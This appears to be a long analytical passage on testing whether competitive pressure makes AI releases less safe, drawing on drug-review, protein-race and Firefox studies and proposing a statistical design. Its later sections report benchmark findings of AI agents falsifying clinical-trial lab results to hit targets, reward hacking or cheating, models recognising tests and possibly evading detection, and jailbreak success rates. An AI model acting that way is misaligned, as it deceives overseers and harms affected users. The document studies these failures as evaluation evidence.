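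Someone studying AI launches has similar freedom. They can use the release date or the first press report, which is like choosing an outcome measure. They can also wait for one more launch before publishing, which is like adding participants, or leave out Gemini's image generator as an unclear case, which is like dropping a group.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how absurd the results can be. They found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.04), although hearing a song can't change a person's age. The researchers had tried a third song, checked the results after about every ten students, and adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of a dozen things they had asked about. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

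A researcher can make this mistake in good faith while running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises when the details of that test depend on the data, because different data would have led to a different test that seemed just as natural. In their most relevant example, two psychology papers published in the same journal in 2013 compared women at fertile and less fertile times of the menstrual cycle, one looking at the colour of their clothes and the other at their politics. The first defined the fertile period as days 6 to 14 and compared it with all other days. The second compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, excluding the rest. Both found significant results. The first team said its choice was standard in the field, but the different choice in the second paper suggests that the standard left room for variation.

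A researcher who starts with GPT-4o and Google's conference will naturally choose a window on both sides of the release, while one who starts with ChatGPT and Bard will want a long window before the release, because Google took 68 days to respond. Both choose the window to fit a famous case and then count that case as evidence, though neither is cheating.

In a small study, one such decision can determine the result. In the earlier example of 24 launches, half of them near a rival's, five failures gave a significant result (p = 0.04) only if all five fell in one group. Suppose all five were near a rival's launch. If a different date moves one of them out of the window, the failures are now four of the 11 launches near a rival's and one of the other 13, and the p-value rises to 0.14.

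### Fixing the rules and reporting every result

The simplest remedy is to choose and publish the dates, window, direction and list of rivals before looking at which launches failed. Simmons and colleagues ask for less. They say researchers should decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, list everything they measured and, if they exclude observations, also show the result with those observations included. In a study of launches, that would mean publishing every date collected for each product and rerunning the test with any disputed failures that were excluded.

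Simmons and colleagues reject the common alternative of requiring a smaller p-value, because how much smaller it should be depends on how many choices contributed to a finding, which is unclear.

Advance registration is of limited help here because researchers already know the famous cases. Anyone who writes a rule today knows that a window extending both before and after a launch will include the GPT-4o case. A researcher could use the old cases to design the rule and test it only on launches whose outcomes are still unknown, but it would take a long time for enough failures to accumulate.

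A single registered rule may also turn out to be a poor one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, suggest reporting every analysis that is reasonable, valid and not redundant. They reanalysed a study that found that hurricanes with feminine names killed more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure a name's femininity, produced 1,728 reasonable analyses. Most agreed in direction with the original study, but only 37 were statistically significant.

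The analyses share the same data, so their results tend to be significant or non-significant together, and counting the significant ones is not enough. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the hurricanes' names, rerun all 1,728 analyses and repeat this many times to see what results to expect when names have no effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes the same check in a study of birth order and personality. About 10% of the analyses were significant, and the researchers compared that share with the results from 500 shuffled datasets. For AI launches, the researcher would shuffle the failures among launches in the same quarter and apply every dating rule to each shuffled dataset.

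Simonsohn and colleagues limit the set to analyses that fit the theory, and the same limit should apply to the dating rules here. Rule C does not fit, because pressure acts on a developer before release and a newspaper may not report the failure until a year later. It is still worth running separately as a check on press attention. If failures cluster near rival launches when dated by their first press report, but not when dated by release, the most likely explanation is that reporters were watching more closely in those weeks. If the clustering appears only when later launches are counted, the case for pressure requires evidence that developers knew those launches were coming.

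## What studies of rushing in other fields found

AI launches can't clearly show whether rushing causes failures, because there have been too few of them and many could reasonably be given more than one date. Drug regulators, biologists and browser developers also work against deadlines and rivals, and they keep better records. Research on these groups can show how much damage rushing does and what goes wrong when researchers try to measure it, though not whether Google or OpenAI cut safety tests because of a competitor.

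### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed a law charging drug companies fees to fund extra reviewers. In return, the FDA had to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, cut to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. But once a drug's review was late, reviewers had much less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the target.

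Researchers can therefore compare drugs that the FDA approved just before the deadline, when the pressure was greatest, with drugs it approved earlier or later. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) made this comparison and found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Of 97 drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later faced a safety withdrawal or a severe new warning, compared with 3% of 216 others.

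Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal. The agency disputed some of the dates and found no significant difference between the groups. Carpenter's team then corrected its data, and the gap became smaller:

| | First figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Approved just before the deadline | 14% of 97 (about 14 drugs) | 15% of 88 (about 13 drugs) |
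| Approved at other times | 3% of 216 (6 or 7 drugs) | 5% of 226 (11 or 12 drugs) |

Before the correction, problems seemed nearly five times as common among the deadline drugs as in the comparison group. Afterward, they were three times as common. The rate in the deadline group hardly changed, and most of the drop came from counting about five more troubled drugs in the comparison group, out of more than 300 drugs in the study. When failures are this rare, overlooking a few among the supposedly unhurried products can change the result a great deal, and critics of AI companies rarely look for failures among such products.

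The corrected difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test on these numbers gives a p-value just under 0.01, although the test does not adjust for other differences between the drugs. Because so few of the drugs had problems, the FDA's failure to find a significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists. In 2017 Nardinelli, Lanthier and three colleagues published a further analysis that other researchers cite as a challenge to the original finding.

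The dispute also suggests that AI launches will be hard to date. The FDA is a single agency that handles every application and measures its own performance by how long each one takes, yet outside researchers and agency officials disagreed about which drugs it had approved near a deadline. AI launches have no official register, and the possible dates for a product like Bing Chat are years apart. The drug researchers could at least settle much of their argument by checking each drug, because both sides agreed on what a deadline was.

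### What happened at the end of the review

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not already approved. For priority drugs under the new law, this rate was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

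For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline. The shorter deadline seems to be the only plausible explanation for the shift.

Next, the researchers compared what happened to 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. A drug counted as near the deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

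| Later event | Deadline drugs compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most severe | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Safety withdrawals are so rare that the true effect of rushing on them could be modest or very large. The result for discontinued dosage forms is not statistically significant, and companies often drop a dosage form for commercial reasons.

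Difficult cases may also explain the pattern, because they take longer to review. Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and need the whole period for drugs with worrying trial results, which would cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also repeated the analysis on closely matched drugs, and compared the deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before the law existed. The results were broadly similar, though they varied somewhat with the method. These adjustments can't account for everything a reviewer sees in the trial data, so difficulty could still explain some of the result. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were probably the hardest cases of all. If difficulty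 were the whole explanation, including those drugs should have made the deadline drugs look safer by comparison.

There is less evidence on how deadlines cause harm. In the last weeks of a review, the FDA consults outside experts and settles the label, which tells doctors about doses, side effects and patients who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels" at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadline law were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before the deadline seemed even less likely to do so, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

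If this explanation is right, the FDA may have approved many of the same drugs it would have approved with more time, but with worse instructions for use. Rushing would then have harmed the final judgment of the evidence more than its collection. GPT-4o's launch had a similar weakness, since OpenAI's internal advisory group had little time to study the test results.

### Deadlines that nobody set

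Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries.

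None of these agencies seems to have had a formal annual quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a natural break. This fits well with their finding that December approvals rose most in years when an agency had approved relatively few drugs in the earlier months.

The researchers then counted reports of side effects in the United States and Europe, the only places with suitable data. After controlling for disease and year, they found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than others. The link was stronger in years when December had an especially large share of approvals. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, as one would expect if American officials were hurrying to leave for the holiday. Lunar New Year made no difference in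 either place. Comparisons with countries where a holiday should not matter are more convincing than the December figure alone.

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing weak applications to come up for decision in December. Drugs whose application dates put their deadlines in December had no more side effects than others. December drugs were also no more novel.

The 20% figure is uncertain. For the United States, the estimate with the strictest controls narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysis also counts a drug once for each disease it treats, which may make the results seem more precise than they are. Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, though controlling for market size did not change the American results. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.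 That calculation counts each extra report of a death as a death caused by the rush, so it is best read as a rough guess.

The officials in this study rushed even though they had no competitor. Evidence that an AI company rushed a product is therefore not enough to show that a rival caused the rush. For instance, if several companies push products out before the same winter break, the launches may be rushed and close together without any rival being the cause.

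### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biology is the closest parallel to the AI market, because the pressure there comes from rivals rather than regulators. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, and several teams may be working on the same protein without knowing it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied whether this competition makes the work worse.

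They start with a simple model. A scientist who has begun a project chooses how long to work on it, *m*, to get the largest value of

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*π* × *first prize* + (1 − *π*) × *second prize*]

Here the first factor discounts later rewards, *π* is the chance of finishing first, *P* is the project's potential importance, and *Q*(*m*) is its quality, which improves with time. More work raises *Q* but lowers *π*.

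Suppose that a few more months of work would raise a paper's quality from 0.7 to 0.8 but reduce the chance of publishing first from 90% to 60%, and that second place earns half the credit. Ignoring any other drawback of delay, publishing now is worth 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The scientist should therefore publish now, although waiting would be better if there were no rival. The scientist only has to believe that a rival may be close for this to happen, whatever the rival actually does.

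Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will do their most hurried work on the proteins that matter most. To test this, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit finished structures. Unusually, the archive calculates or checks several measures of quality for each structure, such as how sharp the underlying data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. Authors can't exaggerate these scores, which don't depend on whether anyone finds the protein interesting.

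Hill and Stein used a protein's estimated potential as a proxy for the competition each team expected, which they could not observe. They estimated potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the work, based on facts known before the project began: the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene behind it and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in citations, but proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a known race than those at the 10th.

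Scientists in ordinary university and company laboratories took an average of about 1.8 years to finish low-potential structures and about two and a half months less to finish high-potential ones. The high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is a large difference. Most of the quality difference remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics can't explain most of it. The difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

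Popular proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for size, the best available sign of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better check came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map many kinds of protein for everyone's use. They publish a paper on only about a fifth of their structures and have much less reason to care about being first. If popular proteins were just harder, these groups should have done equally badly on them.

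| Change in quality from low- to high-potential proteins | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | −0.65 |
| Structural-genomics groups | −0.26 |
| Difference, attributed to competition | −0.39 |

These figures are the study's estimates multiplied by the 32-point gap in predicted citation rank between high- and low-potential proteins. The two kinds of team did about equally good work on unimportant proteins and differed only where competition was fierce. The −0.39 figure is probably the best single estimate of how much racing reduces quality in this field. Hill and Stein consider it conservative because the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too.

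The structural-genomics groups also deposited a typical structure more than a year sooner than ordinary laboratories did, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Yet the quality of their structures was as good or better. A short project is not necessarily a rushed one, so comparing total times across organisations can be badly misleading. The comparison between GPT-4's six months of testing and GPT-4o's one week has the same problem.

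### Races that happened and races that people expected

Hill and Stein also checked more directly whether a race had occurred. They counted a race when the winning team released its structure after the losing team had deposited its own. Teams in these races finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were only 0.018 standard deviations worse, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

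Hill and Stein argue that whether a team is actually in a race is a poor measure of whether it fears being in one. A team may rush because of a competitor who never appears, or work calmly without knowing that someone else is about to publish. An AI company can make the same two mistakes, and a study that counts days to a rival's launch would put it in the wrong group in both cases.

To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more interest because of their medical uses, and work on them was 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race. By this method, that modest increase in competition was associated with about two months less work and a drop in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. The method is valid only if human proteins have no other reason to differ in quality. They are slightly less complex on average, which is reassuring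 because it means greater complexity can't explain the lower quality.

Noise in the measure of races probably isn't the full explanation, though. It should shrink the time and quality estimates by roughly the same proportion, but the quality estimate shrank far more. Perhaps two teams are most likely to finish together when a protein is easy, which would hide some of the damage from rushing. Or human proteins may differ in some way that Hill and Stein did not measure.

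Hill and Stein avoided both problems with a survey experiment that assigned competition at random. They asked active structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them that a rival was probably working on the same thing. Those respondents expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for people who thought nobody else was working on it. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, by 3.4% on an overall index and by 5 to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating a key experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied. The true effect could well be larger, because people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

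Scientists hurry like this even though they can usually still publish if another team beats them. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. People can take shortcuts even when the winner doesn't get all the rewards. AI companies are in a similar position, since their customers don't all leave when a rival launches first.

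### Firefox and the six-week release

Software is a counterexample because faster releases did not clearly make it worse. In March 2011 Mozilla switched from releasing a major version of its Firefox browser roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks, partly because Mozilla was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already had a fast release schedule. Mozilla argued at the time that "small, frequent releases improve quality".

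In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared two major versions from the old schedule with five from the new one, along with the minor updates to each. After adjusting for the time between versions, they found no significant difference in the number of bugs users encountered after a release (p = 0.3). The number of crashes per day was also similar. But when the new versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user opened the browser, and that difference was far too large to be chance.

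The same group extended the work in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015). Developers fixed bugs faster under the rapid-release schedule, but they fixed a smaller share of them and pushed the harder ones into later versions. Counting bugs alone would miss this, because a company under constant time pressure may keep its total number of faults steady while the difficult ones accumulate.

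Mozilla's new schedule still gave each new feature at least 18 weeks of testing. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, with about 100,000, one million and ten million people, before it reached the general public. Mozilla could release often because it was working on several versions at once, and a feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next one. That removes much of the reason to rush, since missing a release delays a feature by six weeks instead of a year.

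The "no difference" result for bugs is weak evidence on its own, because the study covered only seven major versions. It also counted only bugs linked to crashes, which the browser reports automatically. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user doesn't crash, so its maker gets no automatic report. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that AI companies became careless merely because they release models more often, since how they organise testing matters too.

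### What may carry over to AI launches

None of these studies combines the two things that the commercial-pressure hypothesis is about, rivals and launch dates. The drug studies have exact dates but no rivals. The protein study has rivals, but it measures how contested a project was, not how close a competitor's publication came. Firefox had a rival, but the pressure changed its schedule permanently. They are also far better supplied with data than a study of AI launches could be, except for the one on Firefox:

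| Subject | Cases | Source of pressure | Measure of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs near a legal deadline | 337 drugs | Deadline known from the start | Official warnings and withdrawals |
| Drugs near the year's end | More than 8,000 approvals | Calendar | Reports of side effects |
| Protein structures | 20,434 structures | Rivals who may publish first | Scores from a central archive |
| Firefox | 7 major versions | New six-week schedule | Bugs and crashes |
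| AI models, 2023 to mid-August 2026 | 73 launches by three companies | Rival launches, which a company may or may not foresee | News reports, lawsuits and companies' own admissions |

The best-supported finding is that people bring work forward to meet a date that matters to them. FDA officials did so for a legal deadline and apparently for Thanksgiving. AI executives probably do the same, as accounts of GPT-4o's launch suggest. This supports the early stages of the causal chain.

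Rushed AI products are plausibly also somewhat worse on average, as rushed drugs and protein structures seem to be. But we can't assume the effect is the same size. Carpenter's team found corrected failure rates of 15% and 5% for drugs, which had been through years of clinical trials and a review by outsiders. An AI company usually decides for itself whether its product is safe, so it may find it easier to hurry. On the other hand, it can withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, while a drug may stay on the market for years before anyone notices a problem. Even if the effect on AI were as large as the one on drugs, a study would need about 280 launches to detect it reliably.

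The assumption that more time produces better work is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Hill and Stein say their result should hold where quality comes from steady effort, as when a biologist keeps improving a crystal. Some AI safety testing, such as searching for ways around a model's safeguards, also depends on steady effort. But more of the same testing would not have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test, or with Bard's faults, which Google's testers had already found. In such cases, a rival's launch could shorten testing without making the product worse.

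Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality that protein scientists had lost by racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Fixing a chatbot is often much cheaper, which gives its maker more reason to launch early and correct the faults later. The users who encounter those faults in the meantime bear most of the harm.

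## How a test using every release would work

Researchers could measure the damage from rushed drug reviews and rushed protein structures because they had the same facts about every case, good or bad. Nobody has compiled such records for AI launches, though most of the materials now exist. A researcher could run the same safety tests on every release by the main developers and on the version each one replaced, then check whether scores worsen more when a rival is launching. Each release would count equally, whether or not it caused a scandal.

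### The list of releases

GovAI's list of 375 language-model releases is the best starting point because it includes launches that have been forgotten. GovAI built it to find out how often Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed or withheld models in the European Union and Britain, so it compares releases there with releases in the United States and gives a probable reason for each delay. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. This shows that outsiders can sometimes work out why a company released a model when it did, which a study of rushed releases would also need to do. Competitive pressure would be harder to identify, though, because legal obstacles leave clearer public evidence than an executive's worry about a rival.

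For each model, a researcher would have to add its predecessor, the size of the change between them, safety scores, testing time and rival launches around the same date. They would also need to add Bing Chat and Grok, because the four companies do not include Microsoft or xAI, and any missing updates that kept an old name, such as GPT-4o's in April 2025. Withheld models such as GPT-6.1 Astra also belong in the data, in a separate group.

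There is less evidence than a count of 375 implies. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for example, came out on the same day, close to the same rival releases and presumably under the same deadline, so they amount to one launch. Bard and Bing Chat would drop out of the main analysis because they were first releases, so the study could not settle the argument about February 2023.

### What tests on successive versions show

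Newer models are usually safer on average, but an average can hide exceptions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compared three generations of models from seven developers on 119 programming tasks. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that worked and passed security tests than the oldest. But while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, a dangerous arithmetic error, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of it among the newest models. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 worst categories of weakness. A launch study should therefore compare versions on each kind of fault as well as overall.

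*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones broke safety rules less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. Claude and GPT models improved consistently, but Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen did not. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested multilingual attacks that combine images and text, found steady improvement from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, so whether a family has regressed can depend on the test.

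The result can also depend on which model counts as the predecessor. In the code study, Qwen's middle generation was a model specialised for programming. It was clearly the least secure of the three flagships in six categories, and security recovered in all six with the next general model. Comparing a specialised model with a general one makes it hard to separate a change in safety from the effect of a change in purpose.

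*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* reports the sharpest recent regressions. It gives agents simulated jobs in which honest work would miss a target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30, and it can reach the target by falsifying other patients' laboratory results. GPT-5.1 misbehaved in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Claude Opus 4.7, but the rise doesn't show that a rush made it worse, because the comparison skips GPT-5.4, among others, and the decline may have come with an earlier launch. A study of launches therefore has to test consecutive versions.

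Of the nine pairs of models in that benchmark, only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance variation. Even the 11.8-percentage-point fall in Gemini's failure rate could be noise. If a model fails in 20% of 80 runs, the standard error of its failure rate is roughly √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80), or 4.5 points. For the difference between two such models it is 6.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way. Using the same scenarios for both models can narrow the interval, but 40 scenarios are still too few to judge a single launch.

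A new model can be safer than its predecessor on one measure and less safe on another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to trick into breaking its rules, while the UK institute found that Astra departed from safety rules more often. Both findings can be true, because a model may resist hostile users better and still overstep when working alone. The researcher should therefore choose the main outcome before seeing the scores.

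In early December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which applies 17 benchmarks to models from many developers. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection: attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

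These figures compare companies, so they don't directly test the commercial-pressure hypothesis, which is about launches. Google and OpenAI face mostly the same rivals at about the same times, so the huge gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra probably reflects how the companies train their models more than when they release them. The tracker will be much more useful for testing the hypothesis once Gray Swan has run the same tests on several successive versions from each developer.

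Scores from different trackers can't fill the gaps in the meantime. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also measures cheating, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5, compared with Gray Swan's 4.1%. If a researcher used one test for the old version and the other for the new one, the cheating rate could appear to change by about seven points even if the models behaved the same.

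### What the scores miss

Outsiders can no longer test most models once their developers retire them. The missing models would mostly be from the early years, when rival launches were rarer, so the study would lose many of the comparison launches it most needs. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep access to superseded models so that others can repeat their work. Open-weight models can still be tested, but none of the usual examples of rushing is open-weight.

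Old published scores are an imperfect substitute for retesting older models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reused other researchers' results for four older models, including GPT-4o, which was reasonable because the tasks had hardly changed. Developers' reports are harder to combine. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the earlier run incorrectly, and it also changed some of its alignment tests.

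Definitions of a successful attack change too. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* at first counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. Its revised version also requires the answer to be harmful, which cuts Gemma 3's attack success rate from 68.7% to 33.7%. Researchers who test each model at launch and save its answers can later apply one definition to all the answers.

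A fixed list of attacks also becomes less effective as models change. In the Gemma study, attacks developed against one generation produced harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, while new attacks developed against each generation succeeded 12% to 34% of the time. A study that only replayed the old attacks would have made every new version look safe. A test should therefore include both a fixed set of questions and a fresh search for weaknesses, with the same effort spent on every model.

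Scores are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and saw the model reasoning about the evaluation itself. METR warned that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to evade detection. Long-term trends are therefore hard to trust, because a better score could come from a safer model or a more evasive one. But this biases the comparison with rival launches only if models released near a rival's launch recognise tests more or less often than other models do.

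Short tests miss harm that develops over a conversation, as GPT-4o's scores on self-harm requests showed. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had refused harmful requests at first. The models' safety rate was nearly 100% in the opening turns, began to fall around the third or fourth, and reached roughly 45% by the eleventh. Two versions of a model could score the same in the opening turns and very differently after ten. The tests should include conversations of at least ten turns, though even these would not reproduce the months some users spent talking to GPT-4o.

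Researchers should also test the product people use, with its standing instructions and safeguards, alongside the underlying model. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on the chatbot's instructions, so a test of the model alone could have missed the fault.

### Recording pressure and testing time

One group of researchers should decide which releases were under pressure, while another runs the safety tests. The first group would see only material published before each release. A release counts as under pressure if a comparable rival product had just come out or the developer had a credible reason to expect one soon. The rules for dating these events would be fixed in advance.

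Hiding the outcome from coders is hard because people in the field know what happened to Bard. One solution is to give coders a calendar and ask which rival launches each company could have expected in each week, without telling them which releases the study will examine. Two people should code each week separately and publish how often they disagreed.

Even careful coders will make mistakes, because what matters is what executives privately believed. Suppose that a share *p* of the releases coded as exposed were not really under extra pressure, and a share *q* of the others were. If extra pressure raises the failure rate by *β*, the average difference between the groups is

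*β* × (1 − *p* − *q*)

With *p* at 30% and *q* at 20%, the study would see only half of the true effect.

Figures for testing time come from system cards and evaluators' reports, but most are missing. miclchen's collection has 13 entries, with one for Google and none for Meta. miclchen also warns that an evaluator given access seven days before launch may not have spent seven days testing. A better record would give the number of working days each evaluator had, whether they tested the final version and how much of the model they could examine. Companies may be less willing to publish these details after rushed testing, so many of the shortest testing times could be missing.

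Comparisons should stay within one developer and one evaluator. They should also account for the size of the change, since seven days is hastier for a new flagship than for a minor update.

Rivals could also affect safety without shortening testing. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes concerns about rules that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. The study should therefore record changes in safeguards as well as days of testing.

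### A simple statistical model

For each release, the researcher subtracts the old version's failure rate from the new version's. A positive number means that the model became worse. The change then depends on four things and a remainder:

change = *α* + *γ* + *β* × *R* + *δ* × *S* + *ε*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α* | The developer's usual change from one version to the next |
| *γ* | How far changes in that calendar period differ from those in a baseline period |
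| *R* | 1 if a rival launch was near or credibly expected, otherwise 0 |
| *β* | The extra change in failure rate when *R* is 1 |
| *S* | The size of the model change, such as the rise in Epoch AI's capabilities score |
| *δ* | The change in failure rate for each point of *S* |
| *ε* | Everything else, including measurement error |

The developer term prevents one careless company with many contested launches from creating the whole result. The period term matters because safety scores and the number of rivals have both changed over time. If early models made large gains when rivals were few, and later models had little left to gain when rivals were many, rival launches would appear to do harm even if they had no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, misbehaved in only 1.3% of runs on the agent benchmark, so its successor had little room to improve.

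An invented example shows what the size term does. One developer makes four releases in the same period:

| Invented release | Rival near? | Size of change (*S*) | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2 | −1 point |
| B | No | 4 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 6 | +2 points |
| D | Yes | 8 | +3 points |

The two releases near a rival got worse by 2.5 points on average, while the other two improved by 0.5, a difference of 3 points. But the releases near a rival were also bigger changes, by 4 points of size on average. Within each pair, two extra points of size go with one extra point of failure, so *δ* is 0.5, and size accounts for 2 of the 3 points. The remaining point is *β*. The full calculation of release C's change is −2 + 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, where −2 is *α* and *γ* together. Real data would not fit this neatly, and four releases are too few for a real estimate.

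The adjustment could also remove part of a real effect. If a rival's launch leads a company to ship a larger change than it had planned, competition does harm partly through the size of the change. The researcher should therefore report the result with and without *S*. A capabilities score also doesn't measure some changes, such as GPT-4o's new voice, so new features need a separate marker.

This equation should leave out testing time because, under the hypothesis, rivals cause harm by shortening it, so including it would hide the effect under study. A separate equation should use testing time in place of the change in failure rate. If the hypothesis is right, *β* in that equation will be negative. Checking directly whether shorter tests go with worse scores is less reliable, because a sensible company will test longest when it expects trouble.

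Each version's score is used to calculate two changes, once as the new model and once as the old one. If random measurement error makes a score too good, that model's own launch looks better than it was and the next launch looks worse, so the analysis can't treat neighbouring releases as independent.

This design uses information from every release, whereas a count of scandals gets most of its information from the few that fail. The nine changes in the agent benchmark have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If releases in general varied that much, a study would need about 160 releases, half of them close to a rival's, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. That is still more than twice as many as Epoch AI lists for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since 2023, though a larger set of test questions would reduce the noise.

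### A check that should find nothing

The researcher should run the same analysis on what epidemiologists call a negative control, an outcome that the last weeks of safety testing could not affect. A quiz on historical facts might work, because a model learns most of its facts much earlier in training. If models released near a rival's launch also do unusually badly on the quiz, they probably differ from other models in some way besides their safety testing. Perhaps companies bring out weaker models when a competitor is about to launch. Coding ability would be a poor control, since a rushed company might neglect that too.

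Surprise launches allow a similar check. If a developer could not have foreseen a rival's launch just after its own release, that launch cannot have shortened the release's testing. Sora may have been such a surprise for Google in February 2024. If scores also worsen for releases just before surprise launches, competition is not the explanation.

### Patterns that would separate the explanations

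The study tests every release equally, so extra press attention cannot create a difference in its scores. This rules out one of the main alternatives to the commercial-pressure hypothesis. The other alternatives predict different combinations of results.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Near rivals, testing is shorter and safety scores worsen, but quiz scores do not | Commercial pressure |
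| Old faults return after new training, whether or not a rival is near | Fixes that did not carry over |
| Failures are concentrated in newly added abilities, whether or not a rival is near | New features |
| Scores worsen at small updates between launches | Faults from routine updates |
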